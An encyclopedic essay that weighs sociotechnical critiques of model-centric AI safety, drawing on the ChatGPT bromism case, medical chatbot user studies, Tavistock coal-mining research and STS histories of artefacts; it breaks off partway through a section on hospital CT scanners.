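# Sociotechnical accounts of AI harm and the critique of model-centric safety

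## What the dispute is about

Sociotechnical accounts of AI harm trace the harm to models, people and institutions acting together, rather than to a faulty model alone. Some of these accounts come from scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how technology and society shape each other. Engineers who investigate accidents in software-controlled systems reached similar conclusions. Critics from both groups object to what they call model-centric safety, meaning work that seeks safety mainly by testing, training or restricting models. Many AI safety researchers reply that dangerous capabilities arise in the model, and that a change to a model affects every product that contains it.

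### One wrong answer at two levels

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. Over the next day he grew more paranoid and began to hallucinate, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The cause was bromism, or poisoning by bromide, which many over-the-counter medicines contained a century ago. The man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he ate sodium bromide instead, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, although the doctors suspect that the advice concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning.

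The doctors ran a small test of the model themselves. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, and the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Testing a model on fixed prompts or stored data, apart from real use, is called offline evaluation. An examiner could not grade this reply without assuming something about the person who asked, because it may be a fair answer for somebody mixing a cleaning product but is dangerous for somebody replacing the table salt in their food.

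The harm depended on more than ChatGPT's output. The man had studied nutrition at college and felt able to run an experiment on himself. He could order the chemical online. He ate it for three months, and the case report mentions nobody who looked at his plan before he fell ill. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pointed to the company's terms. These say users should not treat the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also said, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek such advice. The company's response therefore relied partly on users' conduct and partly on a change to the model.

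One patient's case cannot show how often such things happen. The doctors never saw his conversation, and the versions of ChatGPT he may have used (3.5 or 4.0) are long out of date. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the same two levels, models alone and people using them, on a larger scale. They gave ten medical scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom could consult one of those models. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that used internet search or whatever else they would normally use at home. The models alone chose the right next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about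 the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. But the models were at fault too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. A test with reworded questions might well have caught this inconsistency. People can also gain a good deal from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students in which those with a language model picked the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without.

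### Model, AI system, deployment, harm, hazard

The parties use mostly the same terms but do not always mean the same things by them. In this report, a *model* is the trained network alone, without the software, people or rules around it. An *AI system* is a model together with its filters, interface and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) use both terms in roughly this way. The *Singapore Consensus* defines an AI system as one or more models combined with parts such as user interfaces or content filters. A *deployment* is an AI system in use by particular people in a particular institution. The same chatbot on two hospitals' websites is two deployments, and if a nurse reads the transcripts in only one of them, the two may differ a great deal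 in how often patients are harmed.

*Harm* is injury or loss to people or to the institutions they depend on. The man's psychosis was a harm; the sentence about bromide was not. A *hazard* comes before the harm: it is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Roel Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes the term from the engineer Nancy Leveson, for whom a hazard is a state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when the surroundings are at their worst. The attraction of this definition, for Dobbe, is that it points designers to the states a system should never enter, so that they can design those states out. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of lessons from disasters for AI developers, contains the same separation between losses and the conditions that can produce them. (AUC, a common score for classifiers, is the chance that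 a model scores a random true case above a random non-case.)

Under Leveson's definition, the hazard in the bromide case is the whole arrangement that lets a layman get chemical advice, order the chemical and eat it with no check along the way. Bengio and colleagues count an event or activity as a hazard, so for them the chatbot's reply could be a hazard by itself. Which definition is used determines whether an evaluator can find hazards by reading a model's outputs.

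The term "AI system" has a narrower and a broader sense. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses both. This Google DeepMind paper adds tests of human use and of effects on society to tests of the model. A footnote defines an AI system as a pre-trained model, possibly with further training or filters, that is ready for integration into a product. Later, the paper describes AI systems as sociotechnical because the technology needs both humans and machines to work as intended. Both senses include filters, but only the broader one includes users. Dobbe's 2022 definition is also broad, covering technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together.

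Part of the dispute is therefore about what "system" means. Hardly anyone would deny that "technical measures alone cannot make an AI system safe" if the system includes a hospital's nurses, managers and rules. If it means only a model with filters, the sentence is a strong claim about software, and a developer could reasonably ask for evidence. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objected that the first International AI Safety Report left the user out of its definition of a system, and so described only a technical subsystem. He also granted that measures at that level may help with various risks. Once "system" is replaced by a description of what it covers, he and the people he was criticising agree on quite a lot.

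The remaining disagreement is about consequences. Dobbe worries that a narrow definition of a system leads people to overlook remedies outside it, such as bans, work protocols and staff training requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still leaves people out of its definition of a system, but its definition of safety has changed. The edition Dobbe criticised defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and Bengio and colleagues now define it as a system being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction. This is closer to what Dobbe asked for, because harm, unlike an output, generally cannot be inspected in a laboratory.

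"Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or society rather than directly from capabilities. They warn that in the European Union's AI Act it means risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

### Three claims

The critique contains at least three claims, and writers on both sides slide between them.

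The *conceptual claim* is that safety and fairness are properties of deployments, so a model alone cannot have them. Dobbe (2025) supports it with two examples. Face recognition can work perfectly and still be used maliciously to marginalise a group of people. Weather models in aviation make wrong predictions, but flying stays safe because new measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes. On this view, even a reliable component cannot be called safe apart from the system it is used in. The examples show that a system can be harmful with reliable parts or safe with unreliable ones, but not how often either happens.

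The *predictive claim* is that tests of a model alone predict harm in use poorly. This is an empirical claim, so analysing the word "safety" cannot settle it. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, matched them to the conditions in their scenarios, and compared each model's scores with those of the people who had used it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. This is direct evidence, but it comes from ten scenarios, one style of exam, and models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Even if exams are a poor test of a medical adviser, other tests of models may predict harm better.

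The *practical claim* is that the best place to prevent harm is often outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) support this with the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into opening a malicious link or file. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think scanners and blacklists of web addresses are a better defense.

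Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Grip is a property of a tyre and a safe journey is not, but a workshop that measures grip still learns something about crashes, so the conceptual claim is true and the predictive claim is false. In the phishing case, a model test correctly predicts that criminals could use the model, even though the best defence is elsewhere. The medical experiment can be read the opposite way. The exam questions missed the failure, but part of the remedy may be to train models to ask for the missing symptom and give the same advice for the same complaint.

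Cullen O'Keefe's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), shows how easily the claims are confused. Its title contradicts theirs, but O'Keefe argues that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or its context, and that choosing takes care in each case. This is a claim about where to act, and someone who accepts the conceptual claim can accept it too. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with him. They write mainly about misuse, allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the context, and say that studying models makes sense where the harm comes from overreliance on bad medical advice. So the bromide case falls largely outside their argument.

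### The two positions and who holds them

Critics of model-centric safety argue that laboratory tests mostly miss what decides whether a deployed model hurts people, including the institution's aims, its staff's workload, the chance to appeal, and the people affected. On this view, a developer who certifies a model has not certified the system that will be used on people, and has drawn attention away from the organisations that could have prevented the harm. *Beyond Safe Models* (Ludovic Terren, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that marked candidates down for having attended women's colleges. The tool had inherited the bias from past hiring decisions, and Terren blames the employer's lack of oversight as well as the data. The example is less one-sided than he suggests, since a tester who changed only the name of the college would have found the fault in the model.

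Researchers who focus on capabilities point out that a general-purpose model exists before anyone knows all its uses. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use in open-ended domains. A deployment can be analysed only once it exists, and by then the model may already be in thousands of products, or its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) may be free for anyone to download. These researchers therefore use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, leaving out the context of use. If a model cannot help build a weapon or evade its operators' control, many deployments are safer at once, including those no regulator will ever inspect. Someone can hold this position and still accept that context matters. Its weak point is that capability does not depend only on the model. Developers add *scaffolding*, extra software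 that helps a model perform tasks, and a test without it can understate what the finished product will do.

Several critics recur throughout the literature. Leveson developed system safety, the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, and Dobbe, at Delft University of Technology, applies her lessons to AI. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues described the errors computer scientists make when they leave social context out of a definition of fairness. Deb Raji and Dobbe re-examined a well-known list of technical safety problems in light of real accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who write for the general public. The research institute Data & Society put many of these authors on one reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), together with Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who want AI safety itself to take a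 sociotechnical approach.

Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the international reports, which survey research on general-purpose AI for governments. O'Keefe, a legal researcher, defends model-level measures without excluding others. Weidinger and colleagues take a middle position, calling capability evaluation critical but insufficient. McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, take a similar position in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They use "downstream" safety to mean assessing a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on roads of a certain layout, and "upstream" safety to mean work on frontier models apart from any application.

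Different kinds of evidence bear on the three claims. Workplace studies, histories of particular machines, and philosophical and methodological arguments bear on the conceptual claim. The studies and histories show how people and equipment produce a result together, but they can seldom show how common a pattern is. Experiments that put people in front of a model test the predictive claim, as do records of systems that passed their tests and then failed in use. Accident investigations bear mostly on the practical claim, because investigators have to say what would have prevented the accident. However, they start from failures and do not count the deployments in which a good model test was enough. Records of algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured inquiries into whom a system may affect and how, show whether one popular remedy outside the model has worked. Reviews of existing tests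 show how much evaluators measure beyond the model. Official documents, political analyses and studies of the research fields mostly explain which ideas gained funding and attention, which does not establish that those ideas are right.

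## Workplace studies that produced the sociotechnical idea

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research in British coal mines after the Second World War. The Tavistock Institute, a London centre for applied social science, wanted to find ways to raise output without much new capital, and coal was then the country's main source of power. The newly nationalised industry was mechanising, but productivity lagged behind. Miners were leaving for the factories, and disputes were frequent. Absence among those who stayed averaged 20% across the industry in 1949, according to *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981), a history by one of the founders of the research. That figure does not measure the effect of any particular machine.

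### The longwall and the broken work group

Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the first study in 1951 as *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*. Before mechanisation, groups of two or a few more men worked a short stretch of coal together and did every job on it. They chose their own workmates and set their own pace to suit the group's age and stamina. Mechanical cutters and conveyors then let managers open a single long face, the longwall, and spread the work over three shifts and about forty men, each with one task.

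Trist and Bamforth argued that the tasks still depended on each other but the men no longer did them together. A filler, who shovelled the loosened coal on to the conveyor, had to work with whatever the cutters on an earlier shift had left him, and he seldom met them. If he fell behind, the next shift could not move the conveyor forward. Supervisors had to coordinate from outside the work that small teams had previously coordinated themselves. The miners adapted in ways that made matters worse. Shifts blamed one another, men took days off to recover, and fillers came to treat low output as normal. Trist and Bamforth based this on conversations with miners and on Bamforth's own knowledge of the pits. They had no matched comparison, so the paper offers a plausible mechanism without showing how much the longwall reduced output or attendance.

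They had also seen an alternative, but had to leave most of it out of their published account. In the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where better roof control allowed shorter faces, miners had gone back to self-managing groups while using modern equipment. Trist recalls high productivity and few accidents. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the experiment in print. The board said autonomous groups might succeed on short faces but never on a longwall.

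In *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, Allsop and Wray qualify the story of a machine destroying a way of working. They argue that miners' group autonomy survived repeated attacks from management through new pay systems and new technology. In their account, it ended only with full automation and surveillance that let managers see the work as it happened.

### Two ways to work the same longwall

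Evidence against the board's view came from Durham, where some miners were running longwalls in self-managing teams of forty or more. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book *Organizational Choice*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. One was organised conventionally, with 38 men in 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay note. On the other, called "composite" locally, 41 men shared a single pay note, learned several jobs and rotated through tasks and shifts on a scheme they devised.

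Much of the difference began with workers leaving extra work for each other. In the conventional system, cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set the roof supports with little thought for the pullers, who had to remove them and advance the conveyor. Nobody objected to the extra work, because management paid for it. Trist and colleagues called such work "made work" and estimated that it took up 25% of all face time, compared with 7% for unavoidable interruptions.

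| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Face time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked before the team lost a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

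Raw tonnage overstates the composite team's advantage because its coal was 26 inches thick, compared with 21 inches at the conventional face, though the composite team also had more stone to clear. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could yield at full efficiency. Measured against those estimates, and allowing for the conventional face's poorer haulage, the composite advantage falls from about a half to about a fifth. Trist later wrote that a composite face produced 25% more than a face similar in every respect except work organisation, but the original study does not support so simple a claim.

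Pay also differed: on the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on output, and everyone shared the earnings equally. In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, John Kelly (1978) argued that incentives and harder work could explain much of the gain that the classic studies credited to autonomy. The Durham comparison cannot rule this out, because pay and organisation changed together.

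A less famous comparison in the same research looked at two composite teams in one pit, with the same seam, machinery, haulage and pay agreement. Men on the first panel mostly kept to one job, while those on the second moved freely between jobs. The second team extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the seam thinned and the load per man rose, one-day absences doubled on the first panel but hardly changed on the second. Men on the first panel had felt bound to clear any backlog within the shift that inherited it, whereas the second team spread it over two or three shifts. With pay held equal, the small output gap gives some support to Kelly, and the large difference in absence gives some support to the Tavistock on strain. However, both teams were composite, so their organisation differed less than in the more famous comparison.

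Trist and colleagues admitted that comparing one face of each kind could show the direction of the effect but not its size, and that the best conventional faces would probably beat the weaker composite ones. Even one pair refutes the board's claim that the longwall dictated how men must work. The comparison also gives the conceptual claim some early support, because the accident rate was a property of the team, the pay scheme and the machine together. It is poor evidence for the predictive claim, because the composite team came within 5% of what Trist and colleagues estimated its face could yield after adjusting for physical conditions.

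### Joint optimisation and the autonomous group

Fred Emery, an Australian psychologist who worked with Trist, developed the mining results into a general principle, *joint optimisation*. He reasoned that every workplace has a technical system (equipment, materials, layout), which follows natural laws, and a social system (roles, pay, supervision), which consists of people with purposes. Neither can turn inputs into output without the other, so a change that improves one on its own may damage the whole. For example, setting a separate price for each longwall task gave every group a clear incentive but filled a quarter of the shift with made work. A designer should therefore compare complete arrangements instead of choosing the best machine and then fitting people around it.

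The word "optimisation" implies more precision than the theory has. Trist names economic performance and job satisfaction as the outcomes, but doesn't specify how to trade one against the other. The Durham miners changed the social side of the work without redesigning any machinery, so the comparison tests only the social half of the principle.

The *autonomous work group* was the main way to put the sociotechnical idea into practice. Management gives a group responsibility for a whole task, such as a complete coal-cutting cycle, and agrees the targets and pay with it. Members learn several of the jobs and decide who does what. When something goes wrong, the people nearest to it correct it before it spreads. Supervisors stop directing the work and handle what crosses the group's boundary, such as supplies, maintenance and relations with other departments. First-line supervisors administered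 a price list of 170 items on the conventional Durham face and only seven on the composite face. This freed them to attend to safety, though some felt their jobs had vanished.

From 1964, Emery and his Norwegian colleagues developed a method at the Hunsfoss paper mill for finding where a group could take control. Workers, technicians and supervisors traced each change the material went through and looked for *variances*, the deviations that most affected output, quality or cost. They then drew up a table of who, if anyone, controlled each one. They asked people how they saw their own roles, and followed the problems outwards to maintenance, suppliers, customers and company policy. This order makes the analysts find out what can go wrong and who could catch it before they decide what each person's job will be.

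The groups often did not last. Trist's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania looked for 90 work teams that had existed in one very large organisation over ten years and found two still running. Recession lay-offs had broken up some, and others declined after their founder left. At a textile company in Ahmedabad, India, the automatic loomsheds kept working in groups, while the non-automatic ones gradually returned to conventional methods. In an American coal mine, the first autonomous section did well, but miners outside it came to resent its privileges, and the dispute split the union.

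Trist advised many of these projects as well as writing their history, and this shows in how he explains their setbacks. He suggests that the coal authorities' hostility came partly from "envious attacks" on the innovators, an idea from psychoanalysis. His own history also contains more ordinary reasons, since the coal board was closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset a delicate national pay agreement. The theory is hard to refute if every failure is blamed on an unsupportive organisation. Still, the failures show that a safeguard made of people and routines may need more upkeep than a machine.

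### Principles for designers

Emery contrasted two ways to make an organisation resilient: *redundancy of parts*, with simple jobs and workers who are cheap to replace, and *redundancy of functions*, with people who can each do several things. He preferred the second for workplaces that face constant change. He listed six things people need from the work itself: reasonable demands with some variety, a chance to keep learning, decisions of their own to make, support and recognition, a visible link between the work and their life in society, and the prospect of some desirable future. By 1976 a Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs that met these criteria.

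Albert Cherns, a British social scientist, condensed the approach into nine principles in *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976). The best known is *minimal critical specification*, which holds that designers should specify what a job must achieve, and no more than is essential about how to do it. Another principle calls for controlling variances as near as possible to where they arise, so that a worker inspects his own product instead of passing faults to an inspector. Cherns also held that information should go first to the people who will act on it, and that pay and promotion should reward the behaviour the design relies on. The last principle is that design is never complete, so the people who run a system should be able to keep changing it.

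Enid Mumford, of Manchester Business School, took these ideas into computing from the 1970s. Her method was called ETHICS, short for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems. A design group drawn from the department that would use the computer did much of the work, overseen by a committee of senior staff. The group surveyed its colleagues' job satisfaction, set separate technical and social objectives, drew up alternatives for meeting each set, and looked for the technical and social options that fitted together best. Afterwards it checked how the work had changed. One of Mumford's later projects concerned XSEL, an expert system (software that applies rules taken from specialists) that helped sales staff at Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders. The method gave clerks and sales staff a real say, but only in departments whose managers had already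 agreed to it.

### From the workplace to AI ethics

Researchers on business computing adopted the same vocabulary. Robert Bostrom and Stephen Heinen (1977), in *MIS Problems and Failures*, blamed many disappointing information systems on designers' narrow assumptions about the people who would use them. But the critics who later mattered most to AI came mainly from anthropology and the close study of everyday interaction. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using a photocopier with an expert help system. The system followed a fixed plan and could detect only a few actions, such as the opening of a cover. When a user made a mistake it could not detect, it went on to the next instruction, which the user took as a sign that all was well.

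Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems. Her *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) described how they treated expertise as a substance to extract from a specialist's head and paid little attention to the informal and shared knowledge the specialist relied on. Philip Agre had trained in AI at MIT, and his *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) argued that the field's concepts let researchers redescribe almost any human activity as planning, so they treated objections to those concepts as technical problems. He wanted AI researchers to keep building systems while examining the assumptions behind them. None of the three was testing joint optimisation, and their studies, like the Tavistock's, examined a few settings closely.

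These strands met in research on algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists had been holding workshops on the subject since 2014, and in 2018 they launched a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT. At its second meeting, in 2019, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues presented *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which describes the errors that result when a fairness model leaves out its social setting. By then the term "sociotechnical" drew at least as much on theories of artefacts from science and technology studies as on Trist's studies of coal mining, and many who used it were probably not thinking of him.

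The purpose had also changed. Trist and Mumford wanted better output and better jobs, and they worried about employees, who could bargain through a union or leave. Fairness researchers worry mostly about people outside the organisation, such as a defendant whom a court's software scores as high risk, or an applicant whom a lender turns down. Joint optimisation has little to offer these people, because a debt-collection office could have contented staff, excellent software and a perfect fit between the two, and still harass people who owe nothing.

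Emery had proposed a narrower use of "socio-technical", limited to institutions that depend directly on their equipment to produce something. He would have excluded those whose main business is to maintain norms or the social order. That would seem to leave out courts and police forces, which are among the institutions that fairness researchers discuss most. Mumford's remedy is also harder to apply to them. Her design group could represent a department of clerks, but it is much less obvious who should represent everyone a police force might stop.

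## Histories and ethnographies of artefacts

At Durham, miners ran the same cutting machinery under two very different organisations. Around 1980, STS scholars began to ask the reverse question of how far a designer can determine a social arrangement through the design of a machine. They mostly wrote the history of one device or watched people use one. The devices were ordinary, such as a road bridge, a bicycle and a door, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues later drew heavily on these studies to describe five "abstraction traps" for fairness research.

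### Winner's two kinds of political artefact

Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technical objects can embody arrangements of power, and that scholars miss this if they look only at the people behind the objects. Sometimes a design settles a dispute. In the mid-1880s, while fighting the iron moulders' union, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on largely untested moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

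Langdon Winner's best-known example is a set of low overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about two hundred of them above the parkways. Some had nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Relying on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from his park at Jones Beach.

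A machine can favour some people over others without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it was priced at more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner accepted that the developers had not meant to concentrate the industry. He blamed decades of university research that had favoured large farms, so new inventions tended to favour them too. However, his figures only compare the industry before and after the machine, and the United States also ended its guest-worker scheme for Mexican farm labour in 1964, which gave growers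 another reason to replace pickers.

Winner argued that other technologies require a particular form of authority, or at least suit one much better than another. Any state that owns an atom bomb, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command around it. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim that small, scattered panels suit local democracy without requiring it. Winner also worried that the authority needed to run a technology could spread beyond it. A country that ran its reactors on plutonium, for example, might wiretap its citizens to prevent thefts. He left open whether railways and refineries need a hierarchy of managers or whether their owners imposed one for reasons of their own.

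### The evidence for the low bridges

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) pointed out in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that Caro's account of the bridges rests on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges, measured them and inferred the motive. Joerges added that American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, so Moses could hardly have let them in, and that other roads led to the beaches. Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away.

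Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, also had doubts. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021), he compared the clearances of the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the period, and found Moses's substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives their average as 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet. This weakens Joerges's case, because other planners also banned buses but built higher bridges, and a ban is easier to repeal than a bridge is to raise. But the measurements do not show why Moses built his so low. Campanella had little doubt that Moses was a bigot. In Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he asked how far that prejudice shaped the bridges, and the main evidence on that question is still Shapiro's recollection.

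Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, printed a bus timetable in response to Winner's story about Robert Moses's low bridges. They and the journal's editor had discussed publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published" (quoted in Berry, 2015). A modern timetable is weak evidence about the buses and roads of the 1930s, but their argument did not depend on it. They called the story an urban legend that nobody could finally confirm or debunk. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that people with a practical problem usually have to agree on some version of the facts. He also expected scholars to cite the story less, but they did not stop. For example, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) retells it and lists Woolgar and Cooper's sceptical article beside Winner's as a source.

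Winner's general point holds without the bridges, since his examples of the moulding machines and the harvester do not depend on Moses's motives. But the dispute shows that an analyst has to establish both that the feature exists and that it, rather than a rule or a bus fare, keeps people out.

Some American courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that one such program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) lists this finding among the controversies that turned public opinion against the technology industry. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have both the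 same meaning and the same error rates for each group, so whoever designs it decides which group bears more of the mistakes. The design therefore settles a dispute in Winner's sense. Error rates broken down by race reveal this choice, which a single accuracy figure hides.

Testing the score cannot show whether judges act on it. For *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin observed legal professionals at work and found them dragging their feet over such tools, gaming them and openly criticising them. Where that happens, a biased score may do less damage than its error rates suggest, or more if the judges who follow it are the harshest ones.

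*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* applies Winner's argument about the politics of artefacts to attempts to fool a model with doctored inputs. Protesters might use such inputs to avoid face recognition, so making a model more robust to them, which developers usually count as a gain in safety, could leave dissidents worse off. This is a warning about a possible use of the defences, not a record of actual harm.

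### The bicycle and the face matcher

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, objected to histories in which the best design simply wins. In the 1870s young athletic men admired the high-wheeled bicycle as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call people who share one understanding of a device a *relevant social group*, and they call a device's openness to different readings *interpretive flexibility*. In their view, whether the high-wheeler "worked" depended on which group was judging it.

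There was a similar argument over the air-filled tyre. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the ugly tyre. Once riders who used it began winning races, they accepted it as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such an argument *closure*, and here it happened even though the cyclists never agreed that vibration was a problem. By the late 1890s the low "safety" model with two similar wheels had become the standard bicycle.

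A dispute over facial recognition follows this pattern closely, although *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) analyses it as a problem of vague values. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare members of Congress with public arrest photographs. It reported false matches, 40% of them involving people of colour, and concluded that the product was unsafe for police work. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold, and Amazon replied that this was lower than the company recommends for such a task.

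The ACLU therefore saw the results as evidence of a dangerous product, while Amazon saw them as evidence of misuse. Dobbe and colleagues trace this disagreement to different ideas of protection. Amazon had worked out the design with clients under contract, while the ACLU was thinking of members of the public who had no contract with Amazon. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false matches, but it would not have shown which threshold a police force would choose. Several cities banned their own agencies from using face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during protests over police violence, although no new test had settled the argument.

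Winner thought that histories of this kind stopped too early, explaining why one design prevailed but seldom asking what happened to people afterwards. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) he accused social constructivists, including Pinch and Bijker, of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technical choice". He also asked who decides which groups are relevant, since people with no voice in a design rarely appear in its history. The people in the ACLU's arrest photographs, for example, had no part in its argument with Amazon. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* defends the constructivists by pointing out that Bijker had begun to work on such practical questions, which suggests that the earlier work had not addressed them. Political critics of AI companies have since taken up Winner's concern with power.

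### Scripts and delegated tasks

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist, studied what happened to French electrical equipment sent to poorer countries, several of them in West Africa. In a 1992 essay she argued that designers write a *script* into a device, a set of guesses about who will use it and what they will do. One solar lighting kit had non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires to stop users damaging it by altering it, but these also stopped them adapting it to their rooms or buying spare parts locally. The designers had pictured an untrained user alone with the kit and had left out the local electricians who might have looked after it. In Ivory Coast, customers needed identifiable plots to join the electricity network, so villages that wanted power had to divide up their common land. People sometimes rewrite the script, as when an electrician, tired of complaints about an automatic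 cut-off that protected the batteries, wired a bypass around it.

The bromism case contains at least two scripts. OpenAI's terms describe a user who checks the output with a professional. The reply the doctors got from ChatGPT 3.5 suits somebody who already knows what the bromide is for. The patient fit neither description. Bean and colleagues' test of the models alone also had a script, because it gave the models the whole scenario, as if from a user who leaves nothing out.

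Bruno Latour, another French sociologist, proposed finding out what a thing does by imagining the work people would have to do without it. The standard example is his 1988 article on an automatic door-closer, published under the name Jim Johnson. Somebody who wants a door kept shut can hire a porter, put up a notice or fit a closing mechanism. Fitting the mechanism is *delegation*, the transfer of a person's task to a thing. People then have to adapt to the mechanism. Latour noted that such doors are hard on small children, old people and anyone carrying parcels, which usually means people in badly paid jobs. Joerges stresses that this differs from Winner's view, because for Latour the effect comes from the door combined with the parcel, so a millionaire carrying parcels would have the same difficulty.

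In the bromism case, the exercise shows that nobody was asking the man what he wanted the chemical for. A shopkeeper could have asked him over the counter, but online nobody had to. OpenAI's terms resemble the notice on the door, while training the model to suggest professional advice is closer to the door-closer. Test questions about chemistry would not have revealed the missing task, but once somebody has noticed it, a tester can easily score whether a model asks about the purpose. The task is much easier to notice once the patient is in hospital, so this reading explains the harm without showing that anybody could have foreseen it.

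### One scanner in two hospitals

Stephen Barley's *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986) comes closer to an experiment. Barley, an American organisational researcher, spent about a year in the radiology departments of two Massachusetts hospitals that had bought identical CT scanners and started using them at about the same time. He watched the staff and recorded whether a radiologist or a technologist made the routine decisions during scans.

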